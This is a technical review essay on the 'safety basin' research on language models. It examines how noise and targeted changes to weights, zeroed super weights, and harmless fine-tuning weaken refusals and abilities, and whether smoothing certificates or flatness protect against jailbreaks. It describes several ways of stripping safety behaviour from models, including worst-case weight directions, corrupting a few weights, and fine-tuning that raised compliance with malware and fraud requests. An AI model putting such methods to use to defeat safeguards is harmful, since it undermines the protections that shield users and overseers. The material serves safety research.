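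Gan and Isola argue that the pre-training loss can be flat even where the losses on single tasks are steep, because it averages over many tasks. In the earlier example of a single weight that two data sources pull in opposite directions, a step from 0 to 0.1 lowers one loss by 0.095 and raises the other by 0.105, so the average rises by only 0.005. Half of all small random steps therefore improve the first task and worsen the second, and the other half do the reverse, while the average barely changes.

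The effect is strongest close to the trained weights. In this example, noise of scale σ produces gains and losses of about σ on each task, and average damage of ½σ². At σ = 0.1 the gains and losses are 20 times the average damage. They are equal to it at σ = 2, and smaller beyond that.

In a small experiment, Gan and Isola trained a simple network to continue several kinds of curves, including waves and straight lines. Some randomly perturbed copies of the network continued straight lines better than the original did. Perturbing a network trained only on straight lines brought no improvement, because it was already at the minimum for that task.

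Gains and losses can also cancel within one task. A model that answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly still scores 80% if a perturbation fixes 50 answers and breaks 50 others. A GSM8K curve can therefore stay flat while many answers change, and a vote can benefit from those changes.

The thicket view mostly adds detail to the basin picture. Chen and colleagues define a basin by the average score over all draws of noise, which doesn't measure how individual draws differ. Gains of two to five points from a well-chosen perturbation would hardly show on plots that run from a model's best score to its worst.

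The views conflict over what staying inside a basin guarantees, because a change to the weights can weaken one ability without lowering the average score. The measured trade-offs between abilities are small for random perturbations, but training on a single task could make them larger, as it does in the one-weight example. The seven tasks do not include refusing harmful requests, so the thicket experiments do not show whether a perturbation chosen because it improves mathematics also makes a model less safe.

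## Are the basin walls real, or do they come from the scoring?

Chen and colleagues found walls for every ability when they marked written answers right or wrong, but a smooth surface when they scored by likelihood. Peng and colleagues found a wall only for refusals. If the walls depend on the scoring method, the tests may be creating them.

For someone using the model, the wall is real in either case, because a coding assistant whose programs no longer run is broken even if the underlying probabilities changed smoothly. But the cause affects whether the failure can be predicted. If the probabilities change smoothly as the weights move, a likelihood score could show how close the model is to failing, whereas if something inside the model fails abruptly at a certain distance, measurements taken at shorter distances give no warning.

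### The metric in the disputed experiment

Chen and colleagues explain the disagreement by saying that Peng's group measured capability with likelihood scores, but Peng's group appears to have used accuracy, which is a task-success score. Their appendix describes the capability test as MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt, and their conference slides label its axis "Accuracy".

Chen and colleagues may have had a common shortcut in mind. Many MMLU scripts take the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D as the model's answer, instead of having the model write one. If Peng's group did this, they used likelihoods to pick each answer but still scored each question as 0 or 1.

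The shortcut could also make a basin wall look less steep, because a model reduced to gibberish still ranks the four letters and gets about a quarter of the questions right by luck. The accuracy axis on the slides runs from 20% to 60%, so at most about 35 points separate the intact model from a guessing one, while the attack success rate (ASR) can change by up to 100 points. With a standard error of nearly 5 points on two of the three subjects, a sudden drop in accuracy would be hard to tell from a gradual one.

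Peng and colleagues took one likelihood measurement, and it looks more like a basin than a gradual decline. They computed Llama 2's perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood (NLL), on 80 conversation prompts from the MT-Bench benchmark. Along one random direction, perplexity stayed low until the weights had moved by more than 0.4 of their norm. A smooth curve can still have a flat floor and a steep side. But perplexity exaggerates the steepness, since a rise in NLL from 2 to 8 raises perplexity from about 7 to about 3,000.

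### How smooth change can look like a wall

In the earlier example of a 100-token program, a 1% chance of error per token left only 37% of programs intact, because the chances of getting each token right multiply. An error rate of 0.1% would leave about 90% intact, while a rate of 5% would leave only 0.6%, even though the model would still get 95% of its tokens right.

Multiplying per-token errors can't produce the coding wall on its own. Qwen2.5-7B's HumanEval score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 at σ = 0.003. If per-token errors caused that drop and their rate grew with the square of the noise, the score at σ = 0.006 should still be about 0.60, but the measured score was zero.

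Choosing the top token adds another threshold. A model that always outputs its most probable token makes an error only when noise pushes the runner-up ahead of it. If the top token leads by m logits, and noise of scale σ shifts that lead by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation sσ, the error rate is Φ(−m/(sσ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The rate is tiny while the noise is small, then climbs very fast as the noise grows. The table fits both versions to the score at σ = 0.003.

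| Noise scale σ | Measured HumanEval score | If token errors grow as σ² | If noise must overturn a fixed lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.003 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.005 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 0.006 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The fixed-lead version collapses sooner than the real model did. Leads vary across real tokens, which would make the collapse more gradual. So a smooth drift in the logits is enough to produce a wall about this steep, without any sudden break inside the model.

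This calculation is far from proof that nothing breaks. It assumes that logits shift in proportion to the noise, and Dufour and colleagues found that this approximation becomes poor near the edge. Real programs can also work despite some wrong tokens, such as a different variable name.

### The same argument about model size

Researchers have had the same dispute about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they replotted the results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves, but allowed that some jumps could be genuine. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates their argument with exact-match scores that jump while token probabilities improve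 steadily.

Some jumps remain when accuracy is replaced by another measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) took models from intermediate stages of training and rescored them on MMLU and a Chinese counterpart, C-Eval. In place of accuracy, it used the probability given to the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), and equals 0.75 for an even guess among four options. Both measures still began to improve only once the pre-training loss had fallen below a certain level.

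A measure can also be smooth because averaging hides the failure. If every correct token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.99 and one of them falls to 0.05, the average NLL rises only from 0.01 to 0.04, but the answer is almost certainly wrong. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) avoids this by using the largest loss on any single token, which rises from 0.01 to 3.0 in this example. This measure is continuous in the token losses, yet it follows exact-match success closely. In models trained to add numbers, results still formed two separate clusters under this measure, so thresholding alone did not produce the split.

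*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly criticizes edit distance, which counts how many tokens need correcting. If a model answers 2724 for 4237 + 5487, only one token differs from the correct answer, 9724, even though the model is off by 7,000.

These experiments all vary training or model size, not noise, so we can't tell from them whether Qwen's coding wall is an artefact. But they do show that a smooth average NLL is not enough to conclude that a model's abilities fade smoothly.

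### Reworded refusals

Chen and colleagues reply that thresholds alone do not explain the plateau. In a case study of one prompt with greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable token, perturbed models still refused but worded their refusals differently. The different wording shows that the refusals did not survive merely because the noise was too weak to change any top token.

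Some of the sample replies that Peng and colleagues print show the same thing in Llama 2. Their settings also allowed only the most probable token at each step, so differences in wording came from the weights, not random sampling. Asked for a tutorial on computer viruses, the original model opened with "I cannot fulfill your request". At α = 0.25, it opened by saying that it was just an AI and couldn't create or distribute viruses. At α = −0.25, it solved a problem about a company's spending in different words from the original model's and reached the same answer, $12,000.

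A handful of samples shows that this can happen, but not how often. If noise made a model comply with 30% of harmful requests, a test on a single request would still find a refusal 70% of the time. The AdvBench curves give the refusal rate across many requests, but not the share of those refusals that noise reworded. Refusals are also easy to reword, while programs and calculations allow far less variation.

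The samples are better evidence about the floor of the basin than about its wall. They count against applying the 100-token calculation to refusals, since a refusal survives many changed tokens, but they don't explain why refusals then stop abruptly. The outcome may depend mainly on the opening words. The virus reply at α = −0.25 began "Here are some guidelines", and after an opening like that the model tends to keep complying. If so, noise would change the wording of a refusal without ending it until the noise began to affect the opening words, where a small further shift would turn the whole reply from refusal to compliance.

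This could also explain why Peng's group saw a wall for refusals and a slope for MMLU. Suppose moving the weights by α lowers the model's logit lead for the right behaviour by 100α². If all the harmful requests start with leads between 5 and 7, every refusal flips between α = 0.22 and α = 0.26, which is less than one step on the grid that Peng's group used. If exam questions start with leads anywhere from 0 to 7, they flip one after another as α grows from zero, so the same smooth process produces a slope instead of a wall. The explanation is plausible because AdvBench requests are much alike and exam questions vary in difficulty, but it needs measured leads to support it.

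### Do models beyond the wall comply, or just break?

Keyword scoring can also distort the safety wall because it counts gibberish as a successful attack. Suppose a perturbed model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 40, answers 35 and writes nonsense for the other 25. The keyword-scored attack success rate is 60%, but only 35 replies could be harmful. If the rise in this rate at the wall came entirely from nonsense replies, the wall would mark where the model stops working rather than where it becomes unsafe.

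Keyword matching can also count replies as refusals when they are not. When Peng and colleagues gave the pre-trained Llama 2 the prompt format of the chat version, it often repeated the system prompt, which contains phrases on the refusal list. These replies counted as refusals and lowered the ASR of a model with no safety training. Peng's group chose keywords for speed, citing earlier evidence that they agree closely with GPT-4 as a judge. That evidence came from fine-tuned models, which usually still write coherent text, so it is weak evidence for models damaged by noise.

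Still, the safety wall in Llama 2 doesn't seem to come only from broken text. Peng and colleagues report that the model stayed fluent on MT-Bench even where its ASR was high, except beyond |α| = 0.4, so there seems to be a range of α in which it writes normally but no longer refuses. The basin also kept its shape when Llama Guard 2 judged the replies, although they don't discuss how Llama Guard 2 rated the nonsense at the far ends.

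Low perplexity on the MT-Bench prompts shows that the model is still fluent, but those prompts are harmless, so it doesn't show what the model wrote in reply to harmful ones. The virus tutorial that Peng and colleagues print for α = −0.25 begins by telling the reader to find out the needs of the people they want to help. The model has stopped refusing, but this advice is hardly dangerous. A keyword search can't distinguish it from working instructions, and a content classifier may not be able to either.

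The later scores from Bach and colleagues don't depend on keywords, but they are averages, so they don't show how many replies were harmful, useless or incoherent. Until someone counts these separately, the evidence for where the wall is will be stronger than the evidence for how models behave beyond it.

### Measuring a region without a pass mark

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure how much a perturbed model's output probabilities differ from the original's, without using answers or judges. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At each position in a text, it is the average log of the ratio of the original probability to the new one, weighted by the original probabilities. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed, and it is measured in nats.

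They set a limit, usually an average of 0.01 nats, and define a neighbourhood as all the points that can be reached from the trained weights in a straight line without exceeding it. The local volume is the size of this neighbourhood. Nobody can map such a region in millions of dimensions, so they estimate its volume by sampling:

1. Draw a random direction u.
2. Use binary search to find the distance r(u) at which the KL divergence reaches the limit.
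3. Repeat for many directions, typically 100 to 1,000 for a language model.
4. Average r(u)ⁿ over the directions, where n is the number of weights, and multiply by a known constant.

Some weights have no effect on the test data, so the ordinary volume of the neighbourhood can be infinite. Dinh and colleagues raised the same problem for measures of flatness. To avoid it, Scherlis and Belrose weight each point by how likely it was to be drawn as the starting point of training. The volume then becomes the probability that randomly drawn weights land in the neighbourhood.

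### Why random slices mislead about volume

The average in the last step is correct in principle but unworkable in practice, because raising r to the power n lets a few very rare directions dominate. Scherlis and Belrose work through the case of an ellipsoid, which is the shape of the neighbourhood when the quadratic approximation holds. Its volume depends on the geometric mean of its half-widths, but the squared radius in a random direction is close to the harmonic mean of the squared half-widths, which is determined mostly by the narrow directions.

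Consider a basin with 1,000 dimensions, where the half-width is 1 in half of them and 100 in the other half. A random slice almost always reaches the boundary at a distance of about 1.41, while the geometric mean of the half-widths is 10. A volume estimate from a typical slice is therefore too small by a factor of roughly 10⁸⁵⁰. Increasing the larger half-width from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the volume by 10⁵⁰⁰ but changes the radius in a random slice by less than 0.01%.

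Two models could therefore have identical basin plots but regions of very different sizes. Random slices correctly measure typical-case tolerance, because it is defined by random directions. But they show very little about how much room there is in the flat directions, where training could move the weights with little increase in loss.

Scherlis and Belrose partly correct for this by sampling flatter directions more often and then adjusting the average for the bias this introduces. They find those directions from the running averages of squared gradients that Adam, a standard training algorithm, already keeps for each weight. The result is still best read as a lower limit, because an estimate that is too high by m orders of magnitude has a probability of at most 10⁻ᵐ, while estimates that are far too low are normal. In a small test network, the full table of second derivatives helped very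 little, although its diagonal alone helped a lot. They suspect some form of overfitting but can't explain the result.

### What local volume found in a language model

For Pythia 31M, a small research model with 31 million weights, the estimated probability was one in 10 to the power of 360 million, measured on about 11,000 tokens of text. That is nearly 12 orders of magnitude per weight. The estimate depends on more than width, because the probability also shrinks when weights have moved far from typical starting values. The volume fell quickly early in training, then more slowly and smoothly. The corrected and uncorrected estimates followed parallel trends.

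The result that bears most directly on the walls comes from varying the limit on how much the model's output may change. Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume of Pythia's neighbourhood grew roughly as this limit to the power n/2, where n is the number of parameters. A quadratic bowl would give the same result, because its radius grows as the square root of the limit. Allowing 100 times as much change in the output makes the region ten times as wide.

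If the basin had a real wall, the outputs might barely change up to a distance of 250 and then collapse by 260. Raising the limit 100-fold would then widen the region by only about 4%. In this model, the output probabilities instead seem to drift steadily.

Pythia 31M is more than 200 times smaller than the models with the best-known walls, and it has no safety training. The KL divergence was also averaged over general text, so it could miss a sharp change confined to a few tokens, such as the opening words of a refusal. Scherlis and Belrose suggest computing local volume on a narrow set of inputs, such as mathematics problems. Harmful requests could also be used, but this would not measure the volume of the safety basin, because rewording a refusal raises the KL divergence even though the model still refuses.

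### A test that would settle it

The smooth and all-or-nothing measurements so far come mostly from different models, prompts and kinds of noise. A decisive experiment would take them together. It would use one model with a known wall, such as Qwen2.5-7B, and add the same draws of noise in small steps, perhaps 0.0002 in σ between 0.003 and 0.007. At each step the researchers would record four things for the same prompts:

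- the KL divergence from the original model's outputs
- the largest loss on any token of a fixed correct answer or refusal
- the lead of the model's top token at each position, especially the first few
- the written reply, sorted into correct, wrong, refusing, harmful or incoherent

If the wall comes from scoring, the KL divergence should keep growing roughly as σ² through it, so a divergence of 0.02 nats at σ = 0.003 would become about 0.08 at 0.006. The leads measured at low noise should also predict the noise level at which each answer fails, including the level at which most of them fail together. If something in the model breaks down instead, the divergence should rise far above 0.08 at the wall, and answers should fail at much lower noise than the leads predict.

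## How small is the worst-case tolerance, and what can be guaranteed?

An attacker who chooses the direction can ruin a model with a much smaller change to its weights than random noise would require. Nobody knows the exact worst-case tolerance, because finding it would mean identifying the most damaging direction among billions. Each damaging change that researchers find puts an upper limit on it. A lower limit would require a proof, and the theorem that Chen and colleagues rely on applies to a model with noise added to its weights, not to the original model.

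### Searching for the worst direction

Chen and colleagues search by repeated gradient steps that raise the loss, rescaling the perturbation δ after each one so that it can't raise the loss further just by growing longer. In a quadratic bowl, this turns δ toward the sharpest direction. With step size η, each step multiplies the part of δ along a direction of curvature λ by 1 + ηλ before the rescaling. In the earlier toy model, with curvature 100 in ten directions and 0.0001 in the rest, a step with η = 0.01 doubles the sharp parts and leaves the flat ones almost unchanged. Random noise starts with only 0.3% of its length in the sharp directions, but after 20 steps nearly all of its length is there.

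In all three models that Chen and colleagues searched, knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusals had already reached their maximum loss at the smallest step plotted, so the collapse could occur anywhere between zero and that step. If the plots use the same grid as the raw scores for random noise, with steps of σ = 0.0005, the first step for Qwen2.5-7B is a distance of about 42. The worst-case tolerance is then at most a sixth of the basin radius of 251, and possibly far less. A finer grid or a better search could only lower this limit.

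All four abilities fail together, so the search probably finds directions that break text generation as a whole. Removing refusals while keeping the model capable takes a more selective change, which must be at least as large as the smallest change that only has to remove refusals.

Chen and colleagues compare these cliffs to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network fail. Theorists have argued that high-dimensional spaces almost always contain a damaging direction, even when most directions are harmless. Chen and colleagues suspect that the large number of weights in language models makes the worst direction even more damaging. The quadratic approximation doesn't support this by itself, because adding flat directions makes a random step less likely to follow the worst direction but doesn't make that direction steeper.

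### Models that fail when one weight is removed

Changing a single weight can collapse a model. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-7B wrote gibberish after they set one weight to zero. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and its average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%. Zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights instead lowered average accuracy by less than one percentage point. They call a weight with such a large effect a super weight. Most of the models they examined had no more than three, and none had more than six.

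The super weight sits in an early layer, where it multiplies an already large activation into an enormous one. Skip connections carry this value through the rest of the network, whatever the prompt. The super weight also lowers the probability of common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", Llama-7B predicted "cold" with 81% probability. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9%. Restoring the enormous activation recovered only about two-fifths of the accuracy lost by removing the weight, so the weight must matter in other ways too.

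Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had identified:

| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Science questions before | Science questions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
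| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |

OLMo-7B could no longer predict ordinary text well but still answered 60.5% of the four-option questions correctly, since even a badly damaged model can rank four options. Subramanian and colleagues also zeroed only two of the four super weights that Yu and colleagues list for this model, which may have limited the damage.

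In five other models, including newer ones from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two weights chosen by size alone and measured no effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal. But Yu and colleagues had already found that the super weight need not be the largest, and that thousands of other large weights hardly matter. One of the five models was Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the Llama-3-8B that collapsed in the first test. The newer models may well have super weights in other positions.

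Zeroing a weight moves the model by the size of that weight. Subramanian and colleagues report a maximum weight magnitude of 0.83 for OLMo-1B, so zeroing two weights moved it by at most 1.2. Noise with σ = 0.003 would typically change a weight of 0.83 by less than half a percent. This is how a model can tolerate noise in every weight at once and still depend on one of them.

A training experiment in the same paper suggests an even lower limit. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 largest weights of OLMo-1B on science questions, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 25.3%, which is chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of layer raised accuracy to 64.2%. The optimiser, AdamW, moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each step. Over about 420 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, each of the 100 weights can therefore have moved by only about 0.04,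 and all of them together by a distance of about 0.4. Spread evenly over OLMo-1B's 1.28 billion weights, that distance is equivalent to noise with σ of about 0.00001.

Other work finds the same fragility in larger parts of a model. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that switching off three of more than a billion neurons was enough to ruin a model with 72 billion weights. Across 21 models, performance fell abruptly as more of the critical neurons were switched off. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies models that send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Removing a handful of experts made Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 repeat themselves and lose their ability to reason.

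Single weights seem to matter less in mixture-of-experts models. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, looked for super weights in several of these models and zeroed the candidates. Only the Qwen3 model stopped writing coherent text, and its three super weights lay inside the three experts that Su and colleagues had found. At normal sampling settings, the damaged model often ended its reply at once. The gibberish shown in the article was sampled at a much more random setting. Wesel suggests that computation in most of these models is spread too evenly for one weight to become indispensable, but has not tested this by training models with and without that even spread. Wesel also searched only one type of layer, and large activations with no identified source remained.

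Where a model does depend on so few numbers, deliberately corrupting a few stored bits could be enough to disable it.

### What averaging over noise guarantees

A lower limit on tolerance has to hold in every direction, including directions that no search has tried. Chen and colleagues get such a limit from randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) used this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* to protect image classifiers, adding noise to the image many times and taking the classifier's most common answer. Chen and colleagues add the noise to the weights instead.

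Let p(θ) be the smoothed score, meaning a model's score between 0 and 1 averaged over all draws of Gaussian noise with scale σ. If fine-tuning or an attack then moves the weights by a distance r in any direction, the new smoothed score is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where p is the smoothed score before the move and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the cumulative normal distribution.

The theorem holds however jagged the original score is, even if some models score 1 and their immediate neighbours score 0. The smoothed score averages the original score over a cloud of nearby models, and moving the weights shifts the whole cloud. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so their averages must be close. In calculus terms, we can find the smoothed score's slope by differentiating the bell curve, whose slope is known, instead of the original score, whose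 slope can be unlimited.

The exact formula comes from the worst arrangement of failures consistent with a smoothed score of p, in which every model beyond a flat boundary fails and every model on the near side succeeds. Along the line towards the boundary, the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre. Moving the centre a distance r towards the boundary reduces that gap to σΦ⁻¹(p) − r, which lowers the smoothed score to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

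For Qwen2.5-7B's refusals, Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, the guarantee falls to 0.5 at a distance of 1.28 × 0.003 = 0.0038. The last column of the table shows a more favourable hypothetical case, in which all 100,000 samples in their statistical test end in a refusal. The lower limit on p would then be about 0.99995.

| Distance moved | Guaranteed score if p = 0.9 | Guaranteed score if p = 0.99995 |
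|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.99995 |
| 0.001 | 0.83 | 0.9998 |
| 0.003 | 0.61 | 0.998 |
| 0.005 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| 0.02 | below 0.001 | 0.003 |

So even a perfect result over 100,000 samples would stretch the distance at which the guarantee reaches 0.5 only from 0.0038 to 0.012.

Chen and colleagues list a "guaranteed region" of 0.01 for Qwen2.5-7B. At that distance, their own p and σ guarantee only that the model still refuses at least 2% of harmful requests, which is too few to guarantee safety. The σ = 0.03 that appears elsewhere in the paper would raise this to 83%, but that value is inconsistent with the raw scores.

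The random noise has a length of 251, about 65,000 times the distance at which the guarantee reaches 0.5. The gap comes from the number of dimensions, because the noise extends only about σ in any one direction and the theorem must cover a move in the worst direction. The flat boundary attains the bound exactly, so no proof can improve the bound using p and σ alone. A larger guarantee would require more noise or more knowledge of the model.

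Adding more noise isn't a realistic way to extend the guarantee. The distance it covers grows in proportion to σ, so guaranteeing a score of at least 0.5 after the Alpaca run, which moved the weights by 3.14, would require σ of about 2.5 with p still at 0.9. That is roughly 400 times the noise that brought Qwen's coding score to zero. Even the harmful ten-step run, which moved the weights by only 0.071, went about 18 times as far as the guarantee covers. Chen and colleagues call the guarantee loose and acknowledge that none of the fine-tuning runs they measured fall inside it. Their claim to bound the damage from any fine-tuning is formally correct, but for real runs the guaranteed score is practically zero.

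### The original model has no such guarantee

The theorem compares averages over noisy copies, so it applies only to a model that runs with noise in its weights. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) makes the same point about image classifiers, where the certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier.

Suppose a model refuses everywhere except in a thin strip of weight space, between 0.0009 and 0.0011 from the original weights along one direction. Noise with σ = 0.003 lands in the strip about 2.5% of the time, so the smoothed score is 0.975, and the theorem guarantees that this score stays above 0.5 for any move shorter than 0.0059. But if the original weights move by 0.001 along that direction, the model never refuses when run without noise. The guarantee still holds because the noisy version centred on the new weights refuses about 97% of the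 time.

To benefit from the guarantee, a developer would have to add fresh noise while serving the model, both before and after fine-tuning. At σ = 0.003, this would lower Qwen's score on the coding test by about 8 points. Someone who downloads the weights can leave the noise out, so the method does not protect against the misuse of open models.

Chen and colleagues suggest that one draw of noise can be used in place of the average, and they support this with a second theorem that limits how far one noisy copy is likely to fall below the average. The limit is proportional to the steepest slope of the original, unsmoothed score. A score that jumps between 0 and 1 has no finite steepest slope, and a score with a small one would not need smoothing. Their observation that single draws give similar results is better evidence for the substitution than the theorem is.

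For the original model, then, the smoothing theorem gives no lower limit on worst-case tolerance at all.

### Does tolerance in the weights protect against adversarial prompts?

Chen and colleagues also argue that a wide basin makes a model harder to jailbreak. A language model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a matrix W. Replacing one token with another therefore has the same effect as editing W to give the first token the second token's embedding. The size of that edit is the distance between the two embeddings, so a model that tolerates every weight change of that size must also tolerate the swap.

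If an attacker replaces k different tokens, the equivalent distance is the square root of the sum of the squared embedding distances. Substituting this distance for r gives a bound for prompts. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guarantee again falls to 0.5 at a distance of 0.0038. Qwen2.5-7B's embeddings have 3,584 numbers each, so swapping two tokens whose embeddings differ by 0.01 in every number would count as a move of 0.6, more than 150 times that distance. Chen and colleagues find that some tokens have embeddings close to each other, such as "hi" with and without a leading space, but that only a small fraction of swaps have negligible effects.

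The paper describes the argument as heuristic because it covers only the first layer and small changes to embeddings. It doesn't extend to attacks that change how the text divides into tokens, for example by capitalising letters at random. Many jailbreaks also add whole sentences, a much bigger change than swapping "hi" for a near-copy. As with the earlier restriction, the bound applies only if the noise is present when the model answers.

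Chen and colleagues also reason in the opposite direction, from fragile weights to fragile prompts. If a small edit to the embedding matrix breaks the model, some change to the input vectors has the same effect. But an attacker who can only type has to use real tokens, and there may be no combination of them close to the required vectors. The argument also doesn't cover edits elsewhere in the network, and the super weights that Yu and colleagues found are all in later matrices.

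Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, proved that flatness protects image classifiers from adversarial inputs, but only near each original input. They measured sharpness in the last layer of weights and found that it depends on the size of the weights, the size of the features they act on, and the classifier's uncertainty. The uncertainty enters as the sum of q(1 − q) over the classes, where q is the probability of each class. For two classes, this sum is 0.5 when the classifier is undecided and 0.02 when it is 99% sure, so confidence alone can make a classifier look 25 times flatter, whether or not it is right.

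Walter and colleagues then multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50 without retraining. This changes the classifier's confidence but not which class it ranks first. With a factor of 50, the loss stayed nearly constant along most of an attack and then rose sharply, although the classifier still misclassified exactly the same images.

Walter and colleagues also followed stronger attacks step by step. Sharpness rose as the altered image approached the boundary between two classes, then fell almost to zero on the other side, while the loss kept rising. The attack ended in a wide, flat region where the classifier was confident and wrong, which they call the "Uncanny Valley". Flatness around the original image did not predict this region. These experiments used only image classifiers, and the part of the theory that traces a network's curvature to its last layer doesn't hold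 for transformers, because attention can also add curvature.

Chen and colleagues accept that flatness protects only locally. They argue that local protection is enough for fine-tuning because it moves the weights only a short way, whereas an adversarial attack searches widely for a failure. The basin argument may therefore hold for fine-tuning, but this distinction weakens their case on jailbreaks, which are adversarial attacks.

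Some evidence links flatness to adversarial robustness when flatness is measured on the attacked inputs. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, studied image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples. They perturbed the weights in random and worst-case directions and recorded the loss on adversarial images. Networks whose loss rose less also resisted attacks on new images better. This is a correlation, and it concerns loss on adversarial inputs, whereas the basin studies mostly use plain requests. The closest equivalent for a language model would be to measure the basin on jailbreak prompts and check whether models with wider basins resist new jailbreaks better.

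## Does ordinary fine-tuning leave the basin?

Most people fine-tune a model to improve it at some task, using data that contain nothing harmful. Chen and colleagues expect such training to preserve old abilities while the weights stay inside the basin, and nearly every run they measured did stay inside, judging by how far the weights moved. But harmless data can weaken a model's refusals even when the weights stay far from the basin's edge.

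### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two chat models for one pass over everyday datasets. These were Alpaca and Dolly, both general sets of instructions and answers, and, for Llama 2 only, LLaVA-Instruct, a set of conversations about images. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of prohibited use, and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies that scored 5.

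| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The rise in harmful replies from 5.5% to 31.8% occurred in GPT-3.5 Turbo, not in Llama 2 as Chen and colleagues state. OpenAI keeps GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights private, so outsiders can't tell how far they moved. Llama 2's harmful replies rose from 1 to 53 out of 330, which is still a large increase for a run that followed the official training settings.

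After fine-tuning on any of the harmless datasets, both models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with the other harmful requests. A safety basin measured by average refusal rate could therefore look intact after a model has stopped refusing one kind of request.

Later papers repeat the result on newer models. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025), ordinary training on Dolly left attack success rates (ASRs) on AdvBench of 16% for Llama 2, 49% for Microsoft's Phi-3 and 63% for Qwen2.5-3B. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports substantial damage from Dolly in three more models. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness after training was 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.20 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.22 for Qwen2.5-32B. As described earlier, Max Springer's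 group saw the same effect in Qwen3-1.7B, a 2025 model, after training on only a hundred mathematics problems.

Fine-tuned models still seem to represent whether a request is harmful, even when they refuse less often. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a simple linear readout of the activations can still detect harmfulness after refusals have declined. In their work on restoring safety, Bach and colleagues found that fine-tuning preserves the shape of the loss landscape for harmful content, and they conclude that it shifts safety behaviour instead of erasing it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* lists other proposed explanations, including that alignment mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply and that models revert towards what they learned in their much larger pre-training. None of these explanations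 requires a large change in the weights.

### What counts as benign

Chen and colleagues use "benign" in two senses, and whether these results contradict them depends on which one applies. In their main claim, the word refers only to in-distribution data, and they call training on Alpaca "normal fine-tuning". But in their introduction, they ask why benign data sometimes damage alignment, using the word in its usual sense of harmless. Their main claim is therefore narrower than the question they start with.

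They also use "benign" in a third sense when they call training on insecure code benign for general abilities because those abilities survived. In that sense, benign fine-tuning preserves abilities by definition, so the claim can't be used to predict whether a given fine-tuning run will preserve them.

The narrow meaning gives a testable claim, but developers would struggle to apply it. Someone who downloads an open model seldom knows what data it was trained on, so they can't easily check whether a new dataset is close to that data.

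### Landscapes along training directions

Chen and colleagues draw the landscape for a training run by subtracting the original weights from the trained ones and stretching the difference to the length of random noise. The basin looked ordinary in the direction of the long-context Qwen2.5-7B-1M and narrower in the Alpaca direction. In the harmful fine-tuning direction, it looked narrow only for refusals.

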